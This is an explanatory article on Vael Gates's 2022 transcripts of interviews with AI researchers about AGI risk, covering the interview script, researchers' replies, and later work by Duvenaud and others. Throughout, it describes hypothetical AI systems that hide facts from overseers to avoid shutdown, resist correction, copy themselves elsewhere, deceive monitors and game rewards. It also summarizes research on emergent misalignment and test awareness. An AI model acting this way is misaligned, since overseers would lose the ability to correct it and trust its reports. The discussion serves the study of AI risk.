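# Vael Gates's published transcripts of interviews with AI researchers (2022)

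## What did Vael Gates publish, and how were the interviews done?

On 9 May 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, published the full transcripts of eleven interviews with AI researchers. In each interview Gates laid out reasons to think that future AI systems could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and asked the researcher for a reaction. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose users write a lot about the dangers of advanced AI. It also appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good.

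At the time, the standard evidence on what AI researchers thought about such dangers was a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of people from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates summarized it in a Stanford talk in June 2022. The 352 respondents typically gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task within about 45 years, and their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. These figures don't include the researchers' reasons, which Gates wanted to hear and argue with.

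According to Stanford's biography, Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley in 2021, specializing in computational cognitive science, and built and tested models of how people collaborate. They had also done research affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, so they already knew the arguments well when they presented them to the researchers they interviewed.

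Along with the eleven transcripts, Gates posted an approximate script, some informal notes and the resources they sent to researchers after the interviews. Three helpers had cleaned up the transcripts, but Gates called them raw and published them without analysis. The resources were a reading list. Gates explained in a forum comment that it began as an email draft and kept growing because researchers needed material promptly. Gates seldom included the section on LessWrong and its community, because they thought alignment research should have room for people in universities and companies who would never be drawn to that community. Stanford HAI's page for the June 2022 talk has a similar list: a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, books by Stuart Russell, Brian Christian and Toby Ord, technical work from DeepMind and Anthropic, and fellowships that fund safety research.

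### How Gates found the researchers

Six of the eleven had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 (the conference sample). Gates picked the other five individually because they seemed "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety". These five were generally more senior and worked at specific organizations.

Gates approached the researchers by cold email, giving a topic, a payment and a length of time, as academic surveys usually do. Gates wrote as a Stanford postdoc studying how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field. The email included two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about what attitudes the recipient would like colleagues to hold. It did not mention AI safety, and nothing in it pointed to extinction or runaway machines. Gates made the same omission in a larger, parallel study, and said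 in the Stanford talk that this was to avoid biasing the sample. Very few people replied.

The eleven interviewees talked to Gates on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, accepted payment, and agreed that Gates could release an anonymized transcript. Gates offered them more money than the participants in the larger study, and doubted that the five who were individually selected would have talked without it.

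That larger study consisted of 86 further interviews with conference authors, conducted between 2 February and 4 March 2022 and supervised by an institutional review board, a committee that vets university research on human subjects. The eleven interviews were not part of it, and Gates called them "not a university-associated project", even though the email opened with the Stanford affiliation, which Gates listed among the things that probably helped.

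All 97 conversations took place in February and March 2022, when GPT-3 was the language model people had in mind. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato came out that April and May, and ChatGPT came out eight months after the interviews ended. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and some participants in the larger study brought it up.

### The script, in order

One of the eleven transcripts, *Interview with cvgig* (2022), contains nearly the whole script as Gates spoke it. (The code "cvgig" replaces the researcher's name.) The interview took place on 24 March 2022 and lasted 39 minutes.

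Gates first asked each researcher about their own field, then what excited and worried them most about AI. Gates then asked them to put on "a science fiction forecasting hat" and describe the world at least 50 years in the future, including AI only if they thought it belonged there. This part of the interview took about four minutes.

Then Gates introduced artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as a system with the cognitive capacities to replace all current jobs, whether or not people chose to replace them. Gates sketched a short history, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3, which could write, translate, code and do some mathematics. Gates said the same approach might scale up to very general systems if money, talent and improvements in algorithms and hardware kept coming, or it might reach a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether,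 by either route, there would ever be something like an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and if so when.

This part took more than 18 of the 39 minutes, as Gates asked follow-up questions about what current systems lacked and whether more computing power could supply it. The definition was loose enough that researchers could have had quite different machines in mind when they named a date. For example, an AI that could run a company from a data center might still be unable to fix a sink. Gates later conceded in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that the interviews had defined the term imprecisely.

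In the main thought experiment, the CEO example, Gates imagined telling an AI chief executive to maximize profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Such a machine pursues a mathematical objective, and nobody is good at turning human values into mathematics. Gates suggested that this could get harder as systems grow more capable, because a system that acts in the real world has far more options to search through, including ones no human would have thought to forbid. It may then follow its instructions literally instead of doing what their author meant.

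Gates then presented the alignment argument that a highly intelligent system will end up optimizing something at least slightly different from what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the Stanford talk, Gates gave a real example in which designers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to win. Instead, it went in circles in a corner of the course, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing there.

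Most engineers would respond to a story like that by noticing the problem, fixing the reward and trying again. Gates addressed that response next. Suppose the AI chief executive must get human approval for any big plan, and the humans want a one-page memo. The AI has to leave out most of what it knows. It learns that the humans shut it off when the memo includes certain facts, and it can't make a profit while it is off, so it leaves those facts out. The omission serves the goal it already had, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to deceive.

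The instrumental argument is that a highly intelligent system, whatever its goal, will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or getting in its way, and that this incentive is dangerous. "Instrumental" means useful as a step towards something else. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving itself would help a system achieve almost any final goal, so very different systems might all pursue these things. Gates also liked Stuart Russell's version, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

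The concern depends on both arguments. If people can correct a badly specified system, they can recover from the mistake, even if it does a lot of damage, and resistance to correction matters much less in a system that has exactly the goals its makers intended. But if a system is badly specified and also resists correction, there may be only one chance to get the design right, as Gates told the Stanford audience.

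Both statements are awkward as interview questions because each combines a prediction with a judgment about how bad the outcome would be. A researcher can easily accept that systems will miss their designers' intentions, since current ones do, and still think the result will be no worse than a nuisance. When Gates presented the instrumental argument to the Stanford audience, one person typed that they agreed about the incentive but were unsure about the danger. A bare "I agree" in a transcript is therefore less informative than the sentences around it.

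Gates waited until after both arguments to ask whether the researcher had heard of AI safety and what the term meant to them. Gates had no official definition and called it a sprawling field. Gates next brought up AI alignment, describing it as the part of safety concerned with the longer term. Gates defined it as either building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values" or making sure that an AI's behavior matches its designers' intentions. These aims differ, since a designer's intentions can be bad. Gates then raised existential risk, defined here as the death of all humanity, and asked about the argument that a system at least as smart as people, with reasons to gather power and avoid shutdown, would be an existential risk.

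The interviewer ended by asking researchers what would cause them to work on preventing long-term risks from AI, whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and what they thought of the interview.

Gates did not ask everyone every question. In the larger study, some conversations did not reach the instrumental argument, while others had time for extra questions about policy, colleagues and the public. Gates also varied the wording, sometimes asking whether a researcher would work on alignment, which is easier to say no to than a question about what it would take for them to do so.

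Gates also argued back. When cvgig doubted that the field could get much further without understanding its own systems, Gates pointed to how far DeepMind and OpenAI had come without that understanding. When participants in the larger study proposed switching a dangerous machine off, Gates replied that a machine able to reason like a person would anticipate this. Gates tried to steer participants away from discussing consciousness, because an unconscious system could be just as dangerous. The researchers were therefore talking to someone with views on the subject, as they would in a seminar, and some of what they said was a response to Gates's pushback. Cvgig learned Gates's position only near the end, after asking what the interview was for. Gates answered that they belonged to the alignment community but did no technical work in it.

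### Why Gates published them

Gates wanted to release some transcripts quickly, mainly for people planning similar projects, and thought that reading a couple of them would give these people "an intuitive feel" for conversations with established researchers. The project was an early piece of what its supporters call field-building, work to bring more people into AI safety research. In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), an account of the outreach organization they set up in the summer of 2022, Gates wrote that the overall goal was to get machine learning researchers more interested in alignment.

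The post ends with mostly cautionary advice on persuasion. Gates worried that young effective altruists pictured AI researchers as younger versions of themselves who only needed to hear the right argument. But people value different things, so an argument that persuades an effective altruist may not persuade someone else. Age and standing matter too. Established researchers already have a detailed picture of the field, and fitting a new claim into it takes a long back-and-forth. Gates compared the process to therapy, where the relationship affects how open a person is, regardless of the merits of the arguments. Being friendly, knowing the technical material and having some standing in the researcher's community all seemed to help.

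Gates presented these as one interviewer's impressions. The one about age is hard to check. Gates later found that age made little difference across the whole series to how sympathetic researchers were to the arguments, but sympathy doesn't show that someone changed their mind, since they may have been sympathetic from the start.

Gates found the interviewing tiring and asked in the post for someone to take it over. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that continued this approach, holding one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It then closed for lack of funding.

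### The other 86 interviews

In May 2022, Gates wrote that the transcripts from the larger study would not be made public. But in February 2023, Gates and several collaborators launched *AI Risk Discussions*, a website for the whole series. In their announcement, they offered 83 transcripts, a statistical analysis, and an interactive guide to the arguments. The new transcripts were anonymized and shared with the researchers' permission.

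The 83 transcripts include the original eleven. In the *Retrospective*, Gates counted 72 more, one for everybody who had agreed to publication, which "brings us up to 83/97". So 72 of the 86 people in the larger study (84%) let Gates publish their interviews, and the other 14 interviews remain private. Two researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates publish theirs under their own names.

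The descriptions of the sample do not quite match. In the original post, Gates described the conference group as researchers whose papers had been *accepted*. The website's *Interviews* page lists 92 of them (the 86 plus the six), picked at random from NeurIPS or ICML *submissions*. That would be a broader group, since both conferences reject most submissions. Gates seems to have used the words interchangeably. The recruiting email mentions submissions, and in the Stanford talk Gates said "accepted" when describing the method and "submitted" when answering a question. "Accepted" is probably right, because it is narrower and Gates used it when setting out the procedure. If so, everyone in the conference sample had already had work pass review at the field's most competitive venues.

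## What did the anonymous researchers say about AGI, misaligned systems and safety research, and how did readers answer?

### Cvgig on the road to AGI

Cvgig, a computational neuroscientist, thought AI would change the world less than people tend to assume. In *Interview with cvgig* they described it as a powerful tool for understanding the brain and, for the same reason, for government surveillance and military targeting. They expected that in fifty years there would be self-driving cars and much better technology, but people would be about as kind or as cruel to one another as they are now. Cvgig thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely than AI to make society collapse.

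Cvgig put AGI "50 plus years" away. Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, and cvgig didn't know, so the figure is more a minimum than a forecast. Cvgig hoped AGI would come sooner and that their own work would contribute to it, but they didn't want to see an AI chief executive.

One reason for the long wait was that fast growth may not last. Cvgig agreed that AI capabilities were growing exponentially, but any curve that eventually levels off can look exponential at the start. The standard example is the logistic curve, L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), which levels off at a ceiling L and is halfway there at time m. Long before m, it is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(k(t−m)). Early data therefore reveal the growth rate k but not the ceiling, because a low ceiling reached soon and a high one reached late produce nearly the same early values. This is a good reason not to extrapolate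 for 50 years, but it doesn't show when the growth will stop. Cvgig guessed only loosely that the field might be stuck in ten years or so.

Cvgig also thought the field didn't understand its own networks. Their example was adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd but a network gives a bizarre answer. This made cvgig worry that the networks were not doing what their makers thought. Cvgig blamed the incentives, because companies make money from small gains in performance and most papers at the big conferences report that a method beats its competitors without examining how it works. That is fine until progress stalls and researchers need to understand their methods.

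A LessWrong reader who commented on several of the transcripts doubted this last step. The reader wrote that when a line of research gets stuck, progress usually comes from a side branch that lacks the problem, and seldom from studying the main branch more deeply. In the reader's view, understanding the old chess and Go programs better would mostly not have produced the advances that followed. The reader guessed that about two times in three, theory in statistics and machine learning explains a trick that somebody had already found by tinkering.

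Cvgig saw the remaining obstacles as physical, expecting general intelligence to need an embodied agent that perceives and learns at the same time, and probably new hardware. They had in mind neuromorphic chips, whose circuits behave like the units of a neural network. Because the network is built into the circuits instead of running as a program, as it does on an ordinary computer, such a chip can learn continuously on little energy but can't run arbitrary programs. Cvgig knew of nothing revolutionary that anyone had yet done with one.

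In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly software, so the result doesn't show when a machine could do every job. But the trend has not slowed since, and developers have sustained it without neuromorphic chips or embodied learning.

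### What cvgig accepted, and what they would do about it

When Gates presented the alignment argument, cvgig "completely" agreed, though partly for a different reason. Gates worried that nobody can turn human values into mathematics, while cvgig doubted that a society, or even a single company, could agree on which values to use. Gates answered that an AI might be hard to align even with one person. Cvgig agreed, and added that a system nobody understands, relying on limited human feedback, could go wrong in very many ways.

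Cvgig answered the instrumental argument less directly, saying that it depended on the objective and that it was "pretty ridiculous" for anyone to tell an AI chief executive to maximize profit and not happiness. But the argument is supposed to hold for nearly any objective. A machine built to make employees happy can't do so while it is switched off, so it has the same reason as the profit-maximizer to leave awkward facts out of its memo. Cvgig then cited Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of simple rules producing perverse results in a complicated world. That example supports the alignment argument but leaves open whether a machine would resist correction.

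Cvgig had heard of AI safety but not of AI alignment. When Gates asked what would cause them to work on preventing long-term risks, cvgig said they didn't need much convincing, but would want to see that the field was heading for an existential risk within the next few years, or that their own research was adding to the danger. Gates conceded that computational neuroscience probably wasn't adding much, and said the danger was probably some way off, mentioning an estimate of 2060. Cvgig thought people who understand these algorithms have something of a duty to stand up to such problems when they arise, and admitted they could do more about existing harmful uses of AI. For now, though, they had their own interests, and this was "something to get to eventually". They said the interview hadn't particularly changed their mind about anything.

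Cvgig's position was consistent. They accepted that a badly specified general AI would be very harmful, but declined to work on it because they thought it was far away and other people were building it. Evidence about timing might have changed their mind, but more argument about whether machines will misread their instructions would not have, since they already agreed on that point.

In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, the published version of the Stanford talk, Gates (2022) described other researchers' reasons. Some were willing in principle but needed to learn more or wanted a specific problem to solve, because the field hadn't yet worked out its questions. Others wanted to see examples in current systems or felt they were too far from the research frontier to help. One person had tried long-term safety work without ever meeting the rest of the community, and found it depressing. Most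 were not very interested in changing fields, which Gates thought understandable.

Even people who think the danger is close may carry on as before. The journalist Jasmine Sun has gone to AI researchers' parties and conferences in Silicon Valley and interviewed them off the record. According to a podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, some of the researchers Sun describes think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone but are building it anyway.

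### The argument over 7ujun

Readers' longest technical argument was about a claim by another anonymous interviewee, 7ujun, that GPT-3 was too incoherent to be the start of a dangerous agent. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text by a vast number of different people, so it could continue a passage in any of their voices, which 7ujun called personalities. 7ujun thought that if one personality had a goal in the world, whether killing all the humans or something mundane, the others would seriously interfere with its ability to make a plan and carry it out.

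Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing, if there were enough of it. 7ujun replied that this would take an extremely large amount of text. The arithmetic supports 7ujun. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for sixty years would produce about 22 million words, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), around ten thousand times as much.

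The reader who had commented on cvgig also checked the amount and agreed with the repeated "very", but thought developers could work around it by training on everything and then drawing out one personality, or by going over a small body of text many times. People also learn to write from far less text than GPT-3 needed. 7ujun attributed this to people's ability to interact with the world, but the reader wasn't convinced that the interaction had to be real, since a system might get useful data from imagining it.

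Another comment on the thread pointed out a bigger difficulty than the quantity of text. People know far more about George Washington, say, than they write down, so a model trained only on someone's writings would lack most of what that person knows. A recording of everything the person had seen and heard would contain the missing knowledge, but it would also contain everything other people had said and written to them, so the model would pick up the extra personalities again.

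The first reader thought 7ujun had given a fair answer to anyone who expected GPT-3 to wake up like the computer in the *Terminator* films. But GPT-3's task was to produce any plausible text, whereas an AI chief executive would be trying to be coherent. 7ujun had observed that incoherence made GPT-3 less capable. If so, companies that want more capable systems will train the incoherence away, and it will offer little lasting safety. The reader also warned that a model could look incoherent to people and still be learning something coherent that nobody had thought to look for.

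Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on scaling up neural networks, accepted 7ujun's picture of GPT-3 as a crowd of agents sampled from the internet but thought coherence was neither very hard to get nor very important. With an empty prompt, GPT-3 would rarely produce the same character twice, but a couple of words naming a famous person were enough to settle who was speaking. Gwern estimated that such a prompt contained under 40 bits of information, and 40 bits is enough to pick one item out of about a trillion. Everything the character then said would narrow the identity further, and developers could get the same effect by building the prompt in permanently or fine-tuning the model (training it a little more). A character that had written down its plans could resume them later, because each new run of the model would read the plans and predict what that character would do next.

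Gwern's other argument was that different agents in the same situation mostly do the same thing. A stranger who suddenly became a chief executive should usually deal with whatever problem a subordinate had just brought in. Gwern had drunk a lot of tea a few hours earlier, and predicted that almost anyone teleported into Gwern's body would soon walk to the bathroom and use the door to get there. From outside, many such agents might be indistinguishable from a single agent.

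The tea example is convincing about routine behavior, but the instrumental argument concerns an unusual decision, such as hiding a fact from the humans who could shut the system off. Only some of the characters in the crowd would hide it. Gwern answered that decisions this big are rare and therefore easy to keep consistent, which relies on the prompt and the written history to provide most of that consistency.

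Researchers continued to study the inconsistency of such models after the interviews. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) cites findings that a GPT model often understood a mathematics question but failed to solve it, and that its results became less consistent as the prompts got harder. These findings show uneven skill, which a model can have while keeping a consistent character.

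*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, 2026), which bears more directly on the dispute, mapped the internal activity of several language models as they played many different characters. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the helpful assistant that developers train these models to be by default. The models tended to drift away from the assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Holding the internal activity within a normal range along this axis kept the models steadier. So developers did build a stable default character, as Gwern and the other reader expected, but the models still contain the other characters, as 7ujun would have expected.

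Fine-tuning can also shift the default character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AIs should enslave humans, though it often still answered the same kinds of question normally. This is close to 7ujun's picture of several personalities in one machine, but it is less reassuring than 7ujun found that picture, because a model that is only sometimes malicious can pass a test and still do harm at other times.

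### The objections that came up most often

A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* on the EA Forum asked for a list of the usual reasons for not worrying, with replies to each. Gates said that readers could get a sense of these reasons from the six conference transcripts, but that researchers in the larger sample had generally thought through their arguments less carefully than the five who were individually selected. The website's *Interviews* page later listed the most common objections, many of which Gates had already answered in the Stanford talk.

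Many researchers expected the alignment problem to go away in the normal course of building AI. The analysts who compiled this category warned that it combined quite different answers. The best version of the argument is that customers won't pay for a system that ignores what they want, so companies have to keep fixing misalignment to have anything to sell. AI can then do some of the fixing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the example of 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of research in a single year.

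Gates replied that the companies might not have an incentive to get hard-to-specify human values exactly right. The plan also needs AI researchers that people can already trust, so it assumes somebody has solved at least an easier version of the problem. Events since 2022 have given the objection some support. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, though it doesn't consider the problem solved, as its title makes clear. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind *Emergent Misalignment*, takes a similar view in another podcast summary by Qureshi. Evans counts today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods but thinks systems trusted with much bigger decisions will have to be far more reliable.

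Others pointed out that humans are misaligned too. Employees don't share all their employer's goals, and citizens disagree with their governments, yet contracts, courts and elections limit most of the damage. These researchers asked why an AI should be worse than a difficult colleague. Gates answered that most people have little power, but those who lead countries can do great harm. People also share a biology and much of their upbringing, so their values differ less from one another than an AI's might differ from theirs. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* adds that people still haven't learned to get along after thousands of years of practice with human failings. AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses and change much faster, so the old institutions may not fit them.

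Some researchers said that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Most software is imperfect but tolerable, though only because people can correct it, and the instrumental argument raises doubts about whether they could correct an advanced AI system.

The engineers answered that developers will catch the faults in testing before release, as they do with other products. Developers could even build fake situations in which a model seems to have a chance to deceive people or seize power. If the model can't tell a fake situation from a real one, its behavior in the test is good evidence of how it will behave outside the test. Critics reply that a test can't fully reproduce the moment when a system really could overpower its makers, and that a capable model may notice the difference.

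Recent models sometimes write in the middle of a test that it looks like one. Such remarks don't show that a model would act worse in real use, because a model that suspects a test can still behave well for unrelated reasons. But they make good results in such tests weaker evidence than they would have been from GPT-3, and the objection relied on those results.

Cvgig objected to the example of the profit-maximizing chief executive because nobody will give a powerful AI such a foolish objective. This was also a common objection to both arguments. A careful designer might leave the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them. Answering a question after the talk, Gates said that alignment researchers were pursuing this among other approaches. Such a system might also let people switch it off, since anyone who tries to do so probably has information it lacks.

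Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks this puts too much faith in the objective. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and gave them a taste for foods that helped them survive. Wanting tasty food and wanting to survive led to much the same choices until people had the technology to make tasty food that is bad for them. Training might likewise give an AI goals that match the designer's only while its options are limited. The analogy is imperfect, because developers can inspect and retrain a model in ways evolution could not, but *Emergent Misalignment* gives a small example of training that had effects far beyond its apparent subject. Rodriguez (2025) wrote, in an introduction to a September 2025 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that nobody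 yet knows how to specify the values of superintelligent systems.

The other frequent objection to the instrumental argument was that people or a second AI would watch the system, and somebody could always shut it down. A few researchers proposed not telling the AI that this was possible. Gates thought a system clever enough to be dangerous would work that out from what it knew of other machines, and might copy itself elsewhere before anyone could shut it down. It might also deceive a human overseer who reasoned less well than it did. A stronger proposal is to have each trusted model monitor a successor that is only slightly more capable.

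How well this works depends partly on whether an overseer can see a model's thinking as well as its actions. Evans described early results from activation oracles, tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. They can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also produce made-up explanations. They may detect when a planted malicious behavior has been triggered. Evans was less hopeful that they could find one that was still dormant or identify its secret trigger.

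Gates had most sympathy for the objection that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. People who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning and could hardly have made much progress on its dangers. Gates said it would make sense to wait if AGI were 300 years and several paradigm shifts away, but thought it might be 10, 20 or 40 years away and wanted more people to start on the problem now.

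## What did the two researchers who gave up anonymity say, and what do they say now?

The two named interviews are with David Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, and Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University. Gates released them in comments under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* and under the later post that launched the *AI Risk Discussions* website. Gates doesn't identify either man there as one of the original eleven interviewees. Duvenaud's interview took place on 2 February 2022, the day the 86-interview study began, and follows a different script from cvgig's.

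That script had four parts and began by asking what motivated him. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates never used the CEO example or asked Duvenaud to accept or reject the alignment and instrumental arguments, so he gave his views on danger without being prompted by them. He also knew the subject far better than cvgig. He had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and perhaps 400 or 500 on safety research, and called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world".

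### Duvenaud in 2022

Duvenaud guessed that in five or ten years, expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well by human standards. White-collar workers would start to lose their economic position around then, because a developer needs to make only one expert system and its output can be copied. After another five or ten years of falling costs, AI systems would do as much computing as the 10,000 most influential people do in their heads, and then everything would change very fast.

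Duvenaud meant later dates than these suggest. When Gates summed them up as expensive AGI in 10 years and cheaper AGI in 20, Duvenaud said to treat that as the mode of a log-normal distribution, and that the wait would probably be 10 or 20 years longer. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the waiting time itself has a long tail of late dates. Its peak, the mode, is at e^(μ−σ²), and its median is later, at e^μ. If cheap AGI has a mode of 20 years and a median of 30 to 40, then σ is between about 0.64 and 0.83. The chance of an arrival before the mode is Φ(−σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this reading, Duvenaud gave cheap AGI only a 20 to 26% chance of arriving by 2042.

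Duvenaud expected most people to be economically marginal in 50 years. Employers would have a huge incentive to take people out of any process they could, because people are "unruly, and messy, and unreliable". Most would live cheaply in their rooms with excellent video games and better drugs. A minority would still go out, organize things and raise families, and a few would try to overthrow the system and fail. Asked to rate this future, he called it "pretty optimistic", since so many present jobs are miserable. But the loss of usefulness bothered him. Civilization needs people to run it, so even a street cleaner contributes, and he thought people who stop being useful end up with no power. His favorite analogy was that primates once produced something slightly smarter than themselves and slightly unaligned, and no monkey can now give a speech that changes what humans do with the jungle.

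Like others in AI safety, Duvenaud worried about runaway machines, but he couldn't see why they said so little about runaway governments and social movements, which he thought were already dangerous enough to ruin civilization permanently. North Korea had lasted 70 years without AI. Borrowing from the mathematics of dynamical systems, he argued that a system eventually settles into one basin of attraction, a region it then stays in. He feared that the choice was between an endless race to colonize space and a permanent dystopia on Earth. He thought bad governments had so far been too incompetent to last, but that AI would make control easier. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because even if society must settle somewhere, the mathematics doesn't limit it to those two outcomes.

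Duvenaud also expected voters to accept losing power, because the people and systems informing them would have convinced them it was for the best. By the time voters noticed that opaque systems were making most of the decisions, switching those systems off would do too much economic damage. Nobody would shut them down, even though they wouldn't resist, whereas many researchers told Gates that somebody could always shut down a dangerous AI.

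### "Doomed" research and a field that might grow too fast

Duvenaud liked the practical safety work that labs such as Anthropic had begun, which trained a real model on one task and checked whether it still behaved acceptably on a slightly different one. He also thought the work was "doomed", because a system is supposed to optimize what people value but never observes that directly, and people may be mistaken about it, lie about it, or be unable to put it into words. If the system always stops when someone tells it to, it will do little beyond the obvious improvements to people's lives, and will probably end up just feeding them pleasure. If it overrules people for their own good, as a parent might, it cannot be sure that it is right. And with billions of people on Earth, any possible future will horrify some of them.

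So Duvenaud was applying a demanding standard when he judged the research doomed. His argument gives good reason to think that no system can satisfy everybody, but preventing a disaster that nearly everyone would recognize as one is much easier. He also said that there are degrees of horror. He could think of nothing better for the researchers to do and saw "no obvious incompetence" among them, which he considered high praise.

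Gates wanted more people in AI safety, but Duvenaud was "really afraid" of the field growing much faster. He taught statistics, and thought it had gone bad and then wasted everyone's time for about 50 years, because nobody can fire the people who care about pointless questions once they are in a field. In his view, the best work in a field happens just before the field becomes prestigious. People were already stretching the term "AI safety" to cover robot nannies and factory robots. He conceded that the subject's obscurity kept some people out, and he was sorry to have abandoned some of his safety papers halfway. One problem that interested him was how a machine should learn what people want from their actions, since people sometimes do things they didn't want to do, such as crash a car. He had thought the point too obvious to publish, until others published papers like his and researchers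 in the field found them useful.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Duvenaud later led a team at Anthropic that evaluated models' alignment, the sort of practical work he had called doomed. He is also the last of six authors on a paper about what could go wrong even if that work succeeds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilization without any sudden takeover or any machine that seeks power. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people in order to function. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their work. Companies that replace workers with AI get richer, and can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion so that they can replace more. Anyone who holds back loses out to competitors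 who don't. A version of the paper appeared in 2025 as a position paper, a type that argues for a view, at ICML, one of the two conferences from which Gates had recruited.

Much of this was already in the 2022 interview, including the marginal workers, the link between being useful and having power, and the voters who can't change course. Duvenaud brought up North Korea again in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The main new claim is that aligned AI wouldn't be enough. In 2022 the creatures that displaced the monkeys were slightly unaligned, whereas in the new argument every AI may do exactly what its owner wants. Duvenaud also now argued from history that liberal democracy spread because free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. The argument about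 culture, which he credited to his co-author Jan Kulveit, was also new. In that argument, machines will increasingly produce culture and pass it to one another, so norms could develop that are bad for people.

The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that people will own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. By his own account, though, they ended up only a little poorer, so the example doesn't show that people would face a catastrophe. His argument also needs the machine economy to keep doubling until land or energy runs short. A family's acre could then support millions of simulated minds, and letting the family keep it would look selfish. Wiblin pointed out that Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space, so the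 machines would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Duvenaud returned to his analogy of monkeys, this time living in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could protect the forest, but if the city grows piecemeal, whoever lives next to the last trees has a good reason to clear them. He concluded that a stable good outcome probably needs strong global coordination, which could also lock in a bad one.

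Duvenaud said the biggest reason for hope is that aligned AI advisers could warn people in time. But people have seen wars coming and failed to stop them, and governments may not let citizens have an AI that would help them organize against the government. He admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the wealth, called himself an amateur in economics and history, and asked the experts to do better. One of his projects is to train language models only on text from before, say, 1930, and test how well they predict later headlines. Methods that work on the past could then help forecast the 2030s.

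### What the 70 to 80% means

Duvenaud told Wiblin that the chance of doom by 2100 was something like 70 to 80%. By doom he meant the destruction of almost everything he values. People might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He also counted a future in which competition replaces humanity with "relatively interesting" successors. When Wiblin asked him to count such a thriving, competitive future as good, Duvenaud lowered his estimate to 5 or 10%, for the chance that some permanent ruler imposes the wrong values.

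At least 60 of the 70 to 80 percentage points therefore depend on what he values. Someone who agreed with all his predictions but cared less about whether the future is human could report a tenth of his figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" only for extinction while others use it more broadly, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Duvenaud's figure can't be directly compared with the 2016 survey's 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction.

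He gave no such figure in 2022, but he already had the same divided view. He told Gates that whoever takes over will be "having a great time", while people today will have a hard time preserving their values. His view of funding changed more. In 2022 he thought AI safety had more money than people in the field knew how to spend, and in 2025 he called research on ordinary loss of control "massively underinvested in". He still considers that research necessary because he thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover.

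### Littman

Littman has been skeptical about these dangers since well before Gates's project. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, done while he was at Rutgers University, he said intelligence can't be "turbocharged by introspection", because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He gave a 1% chance that a human-level AI running at human speed, with a fast internet connection, would lead to superhuman intelligence within five years.

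He also described a graph he had once made about 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Trying every possibility takes 2^n steps for a formula with n variables, and researchers had found methods that take c^n steps for smaller and smaller values of c. Littman plotted the values of c over time, and a straight line fitted them well and went below 1 in 2050. But if c were below 1, long formulas would take less time to solve than short ones, so the decline has to slow before c gets that low. He thought the graph was fun but had little confidence in it as a forecast.

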